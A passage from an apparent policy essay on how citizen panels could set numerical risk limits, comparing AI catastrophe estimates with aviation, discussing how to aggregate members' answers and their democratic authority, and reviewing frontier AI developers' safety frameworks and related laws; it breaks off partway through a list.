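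### Comparing AI with aviation

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, applied the comparison method to AI. In the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death from flying at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. Based on AI experts' estimates, the risk from AI is 30,000 times higher than the risk from flying.

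Noetel's article does not show the calculation, but the result can be rebuilt. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which fits the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. The article also gives a range of 2 to 12 per cent for catastrophic AI risk by 2100, citing people with good records in prediction tournaments. Those figures match the superforecasters and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which, as Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters put extinction caused by AI at 0.38 per cent. If extinction kills 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, the expected number of deaths by 2100 is:

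(2% − 0.38%) × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 43 million

Over 75 years, that is about 580,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the deaths from flying. The experts' figures of 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction give a ratio of about 28,000. Both results round to Noetel's numbers, so the researchers probably used a similar calculation.

The risk can be expressed in units other than deaths per year worldwide. Each row of the table compares the same estimate of 580,000 deaths a year with something different. The last row is based on the assumptions that an average flight lasts two hours and that the risk from AI is spread evenly over every hour of the year.

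| What is compared | Flying | AI | AI risk ÷ flying risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide in a year | 150 | 580,000 | 3,900 |
| One person's risk: a single flight, a year of AI | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 14,000 | 2,200 |
| One person's risk: 50 flights a year, a year of AI | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 43 |
| One person's risk in an hour | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 121 million | 0.5 |

The first row spreads aviation's 150 deaths across everyone on Earth, including people who never fly, which makes flying look very safe. The last row makes AI look safer than flying, because a passenger is in the air for only a few hours a year while everyone is exposed to AI all the time. A yearly figure seems fairer, since people can't end their exposure to AI as passengers can by leaving a plane. But that is a judgement about what "as safe as flying" should mean, and Noetel, in describing the survey, does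 not suggest that the 94 per cent chose among these meanings.

The ratio also depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill and whose estimate of its probability is used. If a catastrophe meant an event that killed 1 million people, a 2 per cent chance of one by 2100 would cause fewer than twice as many expected deaths as flying. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI advances rapidly by 2030. That would make AI about 7,000 times as deadly as flying even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity. The college graduates surveyed by the institute gave a median estimate of one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. This implies about four expected deaths a year from extinction, so by their estimate AI already comfortably met the aviation standard. Noetel's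 gap combines the public's limit with forecasters' estimates, as the compromise view recommends, so it does not measure how dangerous the public thinks AI is.

The 94 per cent may not have had a probability in mind. Someone who wants AI to be like aviation might be asking for inspectors and crash investigations rather than a limit of 150 deaths a year. Only 23 per cent of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and nine in ten said they would trust AI more if there were measures such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which aviation has.

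Respondents can also ask for more safety without giving anything up. In the comments on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post about the survey's 2024 round, one of the researchers did not know whether answers would have changed "if we made the trade-offs more salient". Some questions in the 2025 round spelled out a trade-off.

### What the Australians would trade

Half of the respondents would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lifespans by 20 years. Noetel rightly presents this as evidence of caution, but it also implies that the median limit for that package of benefits is about 1 per cent.

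The aviation answer implies a much stricter limit. If AI may cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people may have a yearly probability of at most one in 5.3 million, or about one in 71,000 over 75 years. From the same survey, the trade-off method gives a limit some 700 times looser than the comparison method does.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 44 per cent expected AI to be as safe as flying and yet did not refuse the 1 per cent risk. Their answers may be consistent, because the 1 per cent risk came with enormous benefits and the first question included none. Fischhoff would expect people to accept more risk for more benefit. Still, a regulator could not derive a single limit from the two answers without deciding what benefits AI will bring.

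In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. This shows that most people would give up a lot for safety, but not that they find a 0.5 per cent risk acceptable, since they might have supported a further delay to reduce it again.

An analyst could try to find out where respondents would stop delaying AI. Suppose the median respondent would accept a delay of at most 50 years for the same reduction of 4.5 percentage points, or about 11 years per point. Suppose also that every ten years of delay cuts the risk tenfold. The first ten years would lower the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent, a reduction for which the respondent would have waited 50 years. The next ten would lower it from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, for which, at the same rate,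 the respondent would wait only five years. The analyst would therefore stop at 0.5 per cent and report a limit of one in 200.

Few of the 80 per cent would recognise that number as their own. It depends on an invented figure for how long it takes to make the technology safer. It also assumes that people value every percentage point of risk reduction equally, when many will give up more for a reduction that brings the risk to zero. If people's values stayed the same but each tenfold reduction took only four years, the calculated limit would be 0.05 per cent.

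The Australians answered a survey and could not question witnesses or compare their answers with one another's. In a deliberating panel, by contrast, the organiser could show members both figures, one in 71,000 and one in 100, explain that both came from members' own answers, and ask which they had meant.

### When the harm is everyone

Most conversion methods start from a danger to one person, and they can give badly wrong results when a single event could kill everybody. If an event that would kill everybody has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is also one in 100,000. That risk meets North Vancouver's limit for a new house, even though it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year and a 0.1 per cent chance of humanity ending within a century.

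An F-N line limits the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. A line of 0.001/N per year, similar to the one in Hong Kong's 1998 landslide report, limits events with ten or more deaths to one in 10,000 per year and events with 1,000 or more to one in a million. For 8 billion deaths, the limit is one in 8 trillion per year. The table compares this with other rules for the same event.

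| Rule | Highest yearly probability of killing all 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| No more expected deaths than flying | 1 in 53 million |
| F-N line of 0.001/N | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Dutch nuclear line of 0.001/N² | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The third limit is 80 million times stricter than the first because N multiplied by 0.001/N is always 0.001, so an event of any size may cause at most one expected death per thousand years. That is sensible for one hillside, but as a limit for the whole world it is far stricter than anything people require of driving or flying.

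No one drew these lines for such an event either. The "intense scrutiny" region of the graph in Porter and Morgenstern starts at 1,000 deaths, and 8 billion is 8 million times as many. Extending the line that far assumes that people's attitude to a disaster keeps changing in the same way from the loss of a village to the loss of the entire species. They might well want a much stricter limit for extinction, since it would also prevent all later generations from being born, and none of the four rules counts those people. Extending the line can't show whether they do, so someone would have to ask them.

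A line also applies to an area of a particular size. For rock falls, Hong Kong typically applies its criteria to a strip 500 metres wide at the foot of a slope, and Porter and Morgenstern point out that changing the size of the area can change the estimate of societal risk. If 100 such strips each just meet the limit, the whole territory has about 100 times the risk that the line appears to permit. Similarly, if a regulator limited each of ten AI companies to a one-in-a-million risk of causing a global catastrophe, and each just met that limit, the world's risk would be nearly one in 100,000. A panel has to know whether it is choosing a limit for one company or for all of them together.

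Ready-made bands can hide how many people an event would kill. The sample table that Porter and Morgenstern reproduce for large construction projects puts "multiple fatalities" in its worst category of harm and anything below one in 10,000 per year in its lowest category of likelihood. It rates that combination "moderate", whether the event would kill two people or everyone. Engineers planning a pipeline don't need to separate those cases, but a panel on AI would, and it couldn't do so with this table.

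### Combining the members' answers

Even when every member gives a clear number, the organiser has to combine them. For example, five members might want yearly limits of one in 100, one in 10,000, one in a million, one in 100 million and zero.

The mean (the ordinary average) is about one in 500. Almost all of it comes from the member who wanted one in 100, because the other four numbers are much smaller. If she changed her answer to one in ten, the mean would become about one in 50, which is ten times looser, even if the other four members kept their answers.

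The geometric mean multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root. It suits quantities that differ by factors of ten, since it gives each tenfold step the same weight, but here it is zero because one of the numbers is zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst's choice of replacement then determines the limit. Using one in 10 billion gives a geometric mean of one in a million, while using one in 100 billion billion gives one in 100 million.

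The median is the middle answer, one in a million. It stays the same however extreme the strictest and loosest answers are, so members gain nothing by exaggerating. A panel with an even number of members has two middle answers, which could be a hundredfold apart. The organiser then needs a rule, such as taking the stricter one, and should announce it before anyone answers.

Another argument for the median is democratic. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median beats every alternative in a majority vote if members' preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each member has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. A proposal to loosen the limit from one in a million to one in 100,000 would lose because the three members who wanted one in a million or stricter would vote against it, and a proposal to tighten it to one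 in 10 million would lose because the three who wanted one in a million or looser would do the same.

Preferences about risk are often single-peaked, but not always. One member might want a limit of one in a million but prefer one in 100 to one in 10,000, because she thinks the middle limit would be very expensive and still leave people in danger. A second member might prefer looser limits to stricter ones, and a third might put one in 10,000 first, one in a million second and one in 100 last. Two members then prefer one in a million to one in 100, two prefer one in 100 to one in 10,000, and two prefer one in 10,000 to one in a million. Whichever limit the panel adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others. The median first choice would still be one in 10,000, but the organiser could no longer defend it as the majority's choice.

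A majority may also be the wrong standard. If the two strictest of the five members live beside the plant and the other three live far away, using the median lets the three outvote the two who are in danger. The National Academies list other rules for ending a deliberation, including a veto for each participant and a "half veto", which lets any two participants block a decision. If each member could veto a limit they found too loose, the five answers would give a limit of zero. A half veto would give one in 100 million, and requiring three objectors would give the median of one in a million. The committee advised organisations to get participants to agree on such rules in advance, which is easier before they know whom each rule will favour.

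### Votes on the parts and on the whole

The compromise view has another difficulty when analysts build the limit from several judgements. For example, three members using the comparison method first decide which existing risk to start from, and then how many times safer the new technology should be.

| Member | Starting risk per year | Times safer | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
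| Ben | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in a million |
| Chloe | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million |

Two of the three panel members want to start from a risk of one in 10,000, and two want the technology to be just as safe as their starting risk. An analyst who adopts the majority answer to each question will report a limit of one in 10,000, even though two members want a limit a hundred times stricter, one in a million. Combining the median starting risk with the median safety factor gives the same wrong answer.

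Political theorists call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma, and it can also occur with yes-or-no questions. Suppose three members agree that a technology deserves a looser limit only if its benefits are large and the people at risk have consented. One member thinks both conditions are met, another thinks only the benefits condition is met, and the third thinks only the consent condition is met. A majority therefore thinks each condition is met, but only one member supports the looser limit.

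Both ways of counting have merit. Officials who follow the votes on the parts can give a reason for every step, which they need if someone challenges the limit in court. Officials who follow the vote on the whole respect what most members want, but may have no majority behind any one set of reasons. The choice of method could change the limit for a chemical plant or an AI company a hundredfold, and an analyst who sees only the totals would not notice. The citizens in Renn's procedure could keep questioning the experts until they were satisfied. Analysts could likewise bring the calculated limit back to Ana, Ben and Chloe, show them how it followed from their votes, and let them vote on it before it goes to a regulator.

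## Whether a number from a citizen panel would have authority

A panel might vote for a yearly limit of one in a million, and a regulator might write that figure into a plant's licence. The company that has to pay for the extra safety, or a neighbour who wanted a limit of one in 10 million, may then ask why the choice of a few strangers should bind them. The panel cannot defend its limit with data the way an engineer might defend an estimate.

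### Obeying strangers

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to "blind deference". A person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect that someone else's decision will match the one she would have made with the relevant information. Lafont's example is a voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin. A person who knows nothing about a technical question does not defer blindly if she has reason to think that someone else will decide it as she would if she understood it.

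Her distinction fits the difference between estimates and limits. Residents who cannot check an engineer's estimate that a slope fails once in 1,000 years can reasonably rely on it, since they would probably reach the same figure with the same training. But a limit depends on how much they value safety compared with other things, and a panel member's four days of briefing give them no reason to think that the member has the same priorities.

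Supporters of panels often reply that the members are ordinary people because they are chosen at random. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, accepts this in one sense, because panel members are less likely than politicians or lobbyists to have hidden agendas. But a representative sample also contains the public's disagreements. If 60 members want a strict limit and 40 want a loose one after hearing the same evidence, an outsider cannot tell which group she would have joined, and she cannot vote any of the members out.

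Lafont thinks successful deliberation weakens a panel's claim to speak for the public. Members arrive with opinions that resemble the public's, but organisers hold panels because deliberation may change those opinions. If the members then claim to speak for a public that still disagrees with them, Lafont thinks they could become "the ultimate usurpers".

Lafont goes too far when she writes that citizens have no more reason to think that a panel's majority shares their values than that its minority does. If a panel is representative and 65 of its 100 members end up on one side, there is about a 65 per cent chance that a person with no idea where she stands would have joined them. In a reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, Lafont concedes a similar point, that a citizen who accepts majority rule because it most often gives her what she wants is not deferring blindly.

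The same defence works for a median. Suppose five members want limits of one in 100, one in 10,000, one in a million, one in 100 million and one in 10 billion. The median is on average 2.4 tenfold steps from what they wanted, while the limits on either side of it average 2.8 steps. Someone who does not know where she would fall should therefore expect the median to suit her best. But a person who lives beside the plant has good reason to think she would be among the strictest, so this defence gives her no reason to defer to the median.

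### Replies from Fishkin and Landemore

James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, thinks that the gap between a panel's views and the public's is a reason to listen to the panel. His example is from Japan, where the government was considering private pension funds in 2011. Support for the funds among participants in a deliberative poll fell from 69 to 29 per cent once they considered that they would bear the investment risk themselves. Fishkin argues that a government has to follow some majority and should prefer the one that has thought about the question. Outsiders need not follow the panel blindly, because they can see why its members changed their minds.

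This reply is convincing for pensions, where one consideration explains most of the change. It works for a risk limit only if outsiders can trace the number to a reason. They can judge for themselves whether a risk should be "no more dangerous than driving", but they can't assess a median of one in 300,000 presented without reasons. The reasons may also be hard to recover afterwards. In *The Oasis and the Mirage*, the political theorist Théophile Pénigaud de Mourgues reports that participants in two French citizens' conventions he observed often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds, and soon forgot their reasons.

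Fishkin also wants many more people to deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", a national holiday on which the government would pay voters to discuss public questions in local gatherings of about 500. Anyone could take part, and nobody would have to defer to a sample of citizens. No country has held one, and Fishkin now hopes to cut the cost by moving the discussions online.

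Landemore would give panels more power than most of their supporters would. In her model of "open democracy", randomly selected assemblies make the laws instead of elected ones. She points out that elected chambers worldwide contain far too many wealthy, urban and educated men, a distortion she considers much worse than any in a citizens' assembly. But in a symposium on the model, with an introduction by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, Landemore also says that the system needs mass referendums to be legitimate. That requirement brings her closer to Lafont than their disagreement over lotteries suggests.

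Daniela Cammack, another contributor to the symposium, offers a reason to want such votes. If everyone who wished to take part in a decision could have done so, we can fairly infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide. A lottery does not support that inference, because nearly everyone left out had no choice.

### Ratification by a parliament or the voters

North Vancouver's residents recommended their landslide limits to an elected council, which voters could remove. A national parliament could adopt a panel's limit in the same way. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, explain why it matters which body has the final say. If a proposed permanent European citizens' assembly disagreed with the European Parliament and the Parliament prevailed, the assembly would be only an adviser. If the assembly prevailed, a few randomly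 chosen people would overrule the representatives everyone else elected.

One proposed alternative is for assemblies to review proposals from civil society groups, then pass them to a parliament that has to debate them or, in some cases, to a referendum. For a risk limit, a parliament would have to vote on the panel's figure and could change it only in public.

A referendum gives more people a say but usually offers them only yes or no. A voter who wants a limit of one in 10 million might have to vote on a panel's limit of one in 10,000. She should vote yes if rejecting it would leave the industry with no limit, but no if rejecting it would preserve an older limit of one in 100,000. A majority for the panel's number would therefore authorise it without showing that voters would have chosen it. Officials could put several limits on the ballot and adopt the median vote, but whoever picked the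 options would then have much of the influence that ratification was meant to check.

Voters agreed with the assembly in two of the three referendums Ireland has held after citizens' assemblies, according to Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*. On abortion, the assembly had made detailed recommendations, but the referendum was only on whether parliament could legislate. The public might likewise vote to let parliament set a risk limit, leaving parliament to choose the figure.

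Panels may not want their work ratified. Members of the French climate convention chose not to put their proposals to a referendum. Giraudet and colleagues found that members saw the broader public as a possible obstacle to a coherent set of measures, and Pénigaud de Mourgues reports that they ended up distrusting the public even more than the government. A panel that could decide whether to face a vote would be most tempted to refuse when its limit was unpopular. Parliament should therefore decide how the limit will be ratified before the panel meets.

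### What the organisers control

Organisers choose the question, the witnesses, the comparisons and the answer scale. These choices can influence a yes-or-no vote, but they can influence a number more. Suppose 66 of 100 members would reject a waste facility, and a briefing that favours the facility persuades ten of them to accept it. The panel still rejects it, by 56 to 44. Now suppose the same people are choosing a limit, and a list of everyday dangers makes each of them choose one ten times looser. The panel's median also becomes ten times looser, even if everyone who opposed the facility still opposes it.

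Members are also less likely to notice a slanted scale than slanted wording. South Australia's jurors could see that the word "opportunity" favoured the nuclear waste plan, and two thirds of them still rejected the plan. But someone who was about to write one in a million may find one in 100,000 equally reasonable. Several small influences can also multiply. If the time unit, the comparisons and the scale each made the limit five times looser, together they would make it 125 times looser. The format effect in the survey about extinction was thousands of times larger than that.

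The French climate convention gives some idea of how well panel members resist organisers' influence. Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the proceedings, found that the steering bodies' framing significantly influenced members, but that members stayed independent enough to take the carbon tax off the agenda. Pénigaud de Mourgues, one of the group, is more worried. He calls participants "alarmingly unaware" of the organisers' influence and says facilitators worked with few checks. Both accounts can be right, because members may find influence easier to resist on subjects they already have a view on. Most people have a view on a carbon tax before anyone briefs them, but few have one on how a probability scale should look.

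One safeguard is to separate the people who design the panel from those who want a particular result. After the climate convention, the French think tank Terra Nova recommended in *Citizen’s Climate Convention* that such panels have a governing body with varied members that could decide independently of whoever commissioned the panel. In Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens’ Convention*, the guarantors of the later convention on the end of life wanted a governance committee, rather than the facilitators, to lead the major design choices.

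Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, a 100-member American council would choose constitutions for AI models. Members would first receive three months of briefing, with materials compiled by AI experts from government and industry. If a council like this had to set a risk limit, people from the companies it was limiting could help choose the dangers that members compared with AI.

Parallel panels, given different time units, scales or lists of comparisons, would test the organisers' influence directly. Each version would need at least two panels, because panels also differ by chance. Suppose that people's preferred limits are spread in a bell curve on a scale of tenfold steps, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 30 of the middle. The medians of two 15-member panels that used the same scale would then typically differ by a factor of about five. With 100 members each, they would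 differ by a factor of about two. (Members also influence one another, so real panels would probably differ more.)

A fivefold gap between two small panels using different scales would therefore show very little, but a hundredfold gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Averaging answers that far apart would only hide the disagreement. The organiser could instead bring the members together, show them both results and ask them to explain the difference. If their answers still depended on the scale they had used, a regulator should not describe either figure as the citizens' choice.

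Organisers should also publish the briefing, the exact questions and every answer, so that critics can repeat the exercise with another scale. Opposing sides should choose their own witnesses and propose their own comparisons. In North Vancouver, one side might have pointed to the risk of driving and the other to the stricter Dutch ceiling. Letting panel members choose the witnesses is not enough, because the British panel on nuclear waste did so and heard only supporters of nuclear power on that subject.

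AI tools that summarise public comments need checking too. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that such tools have no established certification and tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan are about one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may fold them into a general category or leave them out. A panel that relied on such a summary might never learn that a small group faced most of the danger.

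### People with no seat on the panel

A national parliament can ratify a limit on behalf of its voters, but a large enough catastrophe would also kill people in other countries, who have no vote there. Some of South Australia's jurors raised a similar objection, that Aboriginal people had not consented to the nuclear waste, but most of the people at risk from such a catastrophe live abroad or have not been born.

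The American philosopher Douglas MacLean, who edited *Values at Risk* (1986), examined how consent could justify official decisions about risk. People sometimes agree to a risk explicitly. More often, officials infer consent from behaviour, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay, or imagine what reasonable people would accept. The further officials move from actual agreement, the less consent justifies the decision and the more they need to show that the decision is good. Only the members of a citizen panel actually agree to its decision, and their agreement is evidence of what everyone else might have accepted.

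The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people. He does not treat this right as absolute, because that would make ordinary life impossible. Nobody could drive, for example, if everyone a driver endangers had a veto. Hansson would allow exposing a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test, since most people benefit from it and impose similar risks on one another. A technology would fail it if one country kept the profits and spread the dangers around the world.

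A national panel could easily make that mistake. A country of 400 million people has about 5 per cent of the world's population. If its panel counted only the country's own benefits and deaths, it would ignore 19 of every 20 people killed in a catastrophe that struck everywhere equally. Under Fischhoff's proportional exchange rate, its limit would be 20 times looser than if it had counted everyone. The members do have some reason to be careful, which would also protect foreigners, because such a catastrophe would be just as likely to kill the members themselves.

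If a disaster leaves survivors, their descendants may live with its effects without having agreed to them. Those descendants may inherit some of the benefits, but they cannot impose a risk on people alive today in return, so Hansson's idea of a fair exchange is hard to apply to them. If everyone dies, later generations never exist, so there are no future people whose consent was missing. Someone who thinks losing those generations would be the worst part of extinction needs an argument based on the value of their lives rather than on consent.

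A global assembly would solve part of this problem. If organisers drew 100 members at random from the world's population, about 18 would come from India, a similar number from China and four from the United States. People outside the country developing a technology could then object to a loose limit or demand a share of the benefits. Such an assembly might also reassure rival governments, as Landemore and Tang argue in the case of AI.

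Most countries would have no member on a global panel of 100 people, and 100 people cannot consent for 8 billion. Some members could speak for future generations, but those generations could not correct them. Comparisons would also be harder to use. Roads are several times deadlier in some countries than in others, so "no more dangerous than driving" would mean different limits to different members. Lafont's objection would apply in full, because there is no world parliament or electorate to ratify the result. National parliaments could ratify the limit one at a time, as they do with treaties, but a country that refused could still cause the catastrophe that the others had tried to prevent.

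### What existing limits rest on

It would be unfair to reject a panel's number for failing tests that existing limits also fail. Neither foreigners nor future generations have consented to the American nuclear goals, for example. The table compares the sources of authority for several limits.

| Limit | Who chose the figure | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear goals | Commissioners, after public comment | Later commissioners or Congress |
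| One in a billion for aircraft failures | British and American aviation officials | Aviation regulators or legislatures |
| North Vancouver's landslide limits | Residents, using figures from abroad | The elected council |
| A binding panel's limit | The panel | Nobody, unless the law allows it |
| A ratified panel's limit | The panel, then parliament or voters | Parliament or voters |

A binding panel does worse than the others in the last column. An American who dislikes the nuclear goals has only slight influence over them, through her votes for the president who appoints the commissioners, the senators who confirm them, and the members of Congress who can change the law. But Lafont does not demand direct control, and these votes give the public a way to correct a bad limit. Voters have no such way if nobody can overrule the panel after it disbands.

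Panels do better in the middle column. A citizen living near a reactor had little reason to expect the nuclear commissioners to share her values, and the chance to comment on a draft mainly helps people who know the draft exists. A well-chosen sample of the public is probably a better guide to the public's values. If a parliament can amend or reject the panel's number, the panel adds to the authority of an official limit.

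Some political scientists think that discussions of AI and democracy focus too much on random selection and deliberation. In their view, democracy depends on lasting groups such as parties, unions, churches and social movements. People in these groups learn to bargain with opponents and accept defeats because they expect to meet again. A panel that disbands after a few weekends has no such relationships. When a company later lobbies for a looser limit, there may be no organised group to defend the panel's number.

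They point to the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). A scoring formula weighs factors such as age and medical history, so its weights can decide who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but patients and donors' families later joined. The participants argued for about ten years before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. They settled the numbers without being chosen by lottery, and they had time to get used to one another's reasons.

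Kidney patients, however, know that they are ill, and their doctors can help them organise. The people whom a rare catastrophe would kill usually do not know that they are at risk, and many belong to no group that speaks for them, so negotiation among organised groups could leave out most of those exposed. A randomly selected panel would include some of them, and lasting groups could still question the panel's witnesses and defend or attack its number in parliament.

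## Whether such a number could govern AI systems

Leading AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish policies on catastrophic risk, but most of the limits in them are capability thresholds and give no probability of harm. A parliament that ratified a citizen panel's limit on AI would set a maximum for that probability.

### What companies and laws limit in 2026

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Google treats a model below these levels as acceptable. If a model reaches one, Google must reduce the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" before releasing it. The policy lists factors for staff to consider, including how well the safeguards work and how often similar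 events have happened, but it does not specify what probability of harm would be acceptable.

OpenAI gets closer to a risk limit because it puts numbers on the harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from weapons and from losing control of a model, and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Its rules for accepting a risk do not include the maximum acceptable probability that a panel would supply.

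A developer can apply a capability threshold without estimating how likely anyone is to cause a disaster with its model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI uses "critical" for capabilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. The company could reach this conclusion from tests and expert assessments of the model.

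Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not cause catastrophic harm. Some of its thresholds contain numbers, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but these measure what AI can do, not the chance of a disaster.

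Google also considers the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. Suppose five companies each plan to release a model that would give criminals a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, and the criminals need only one of the five. Each company can correctly say that its own release adds almost nothing, because the other four will go ahead anyway, but the public still faces the 1 per cent annual risk.

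The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Each company that signs the code writes and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the results with criteria they set beforehand. But the estimates may be in words, and companies must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A company could therefore follow the code without stating a maximum acceptable probability of harm.

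California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policies. This may give companies a reason to stay vague, because an outsider could more easily show that a company had exceeded a stated probability than that it had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### How the companies' policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

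None of the twelve stated how probable a given harm is allowed to be, though several described the harm itself. Elon Musk's company xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. An OpenAI policy separate from its governance framework defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If a panel limited the probability of "severe harm" to one in a million per year, the limit would be far stricter under OpenAI's 50-death definition than under the one in this policy.

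The companies did no better on consultation, where almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent for drawing on research and industry forums, neither of which represents the public. Anthropic's newer policy provides for outside reviewers of some risk reports. The company selects them for their expertise and independence, so they can check its reasoning but do not represent the people at risk.

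The grades measure what companies have written, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. The graders also had a stake in the standard. They worked at SaferAI, which had proposed the risk management framework behind the criteria and had helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its policy. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about probabilities, since anyone can check whether a published policy contains a number.

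### The case for stating a probability

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI examined numerical limits for AI in a 2024 paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as the later summary from the AI Action Summit. Their main argument for such limits is that capabilities are only an indirect measure of danger. Two models may be equally good at explaining how to grow a pathogen, but the one anybody can download is more dangerous than the one only vetted laboratories can use.

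Probabilities also put different dangers on the same scale. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unknowingly allow ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other. Setting a limit in advance also prevents a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable only after seeing an unwelcome estimate.

It can still change the estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider the unreliability of estimates the strongest objection to numerical limits. AI has caused few serious incidents to learn from, and researchers do not have a good understanding of why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. With so much uncertainty, a company that wants to release a model can produce a low estimate that looks plausible.

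One suggested safeguard is to divide a scenario among assessors who each see only part of it. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much a model helps an attacker form a plan, acquire a pathogen, grow it, prepare it and release it. This makes it harder for anyone to aim for a particular overall estimate, but it does not protect against a bias that all the assessors share. If each of five probabilities is half what it should be, their product is 1/32 of the correct value.

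As a compromise, the paper recommends that companies define a numerical limit and use it to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Until estimates improve, the limit should inform these decisions but not determine them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

Regulators in other fields usually copied limits from other industries or countries, but those limits vary too widely to give AI regulators much guidance about large disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a survey cited in the paper found acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. When Britain set limits for transporting dangerous substances, it treated a probability above one in 10,000 for such an accident as unacceptable, while Switzerland's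 figure for fixed installations and tunnels was one in a billion. An organiser who told a panel what other industries accept could choose almost any figure in that range.

The comparison with aviation or nuclear power has another weakness. Those industries improved over decades by investigating accidents, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is also meaningful because it came after millions of hours of flying, and applying the same figure to AI would not supply a comparable record.

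### From a limit to a safeguard

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer could turn a probability into rules for its engineers. They think regulators should set the limit through "democratically legitimate processes", which could include a citizen panel. Until then, they want companies to state their own limits and consult the public.

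They illustrate the method with a fictional limit on cyberattacks, which would pass through these steps:

1. The regulator, or a panel advising it, decides that a model may have at most a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage.
2. If the limit covers several dangers, the developer divides it among them like a budget. In this example, the whole 1 per cent goes to cyberattacks.
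3. Experts describe how an attack could happen and estimate the probability of each stage.
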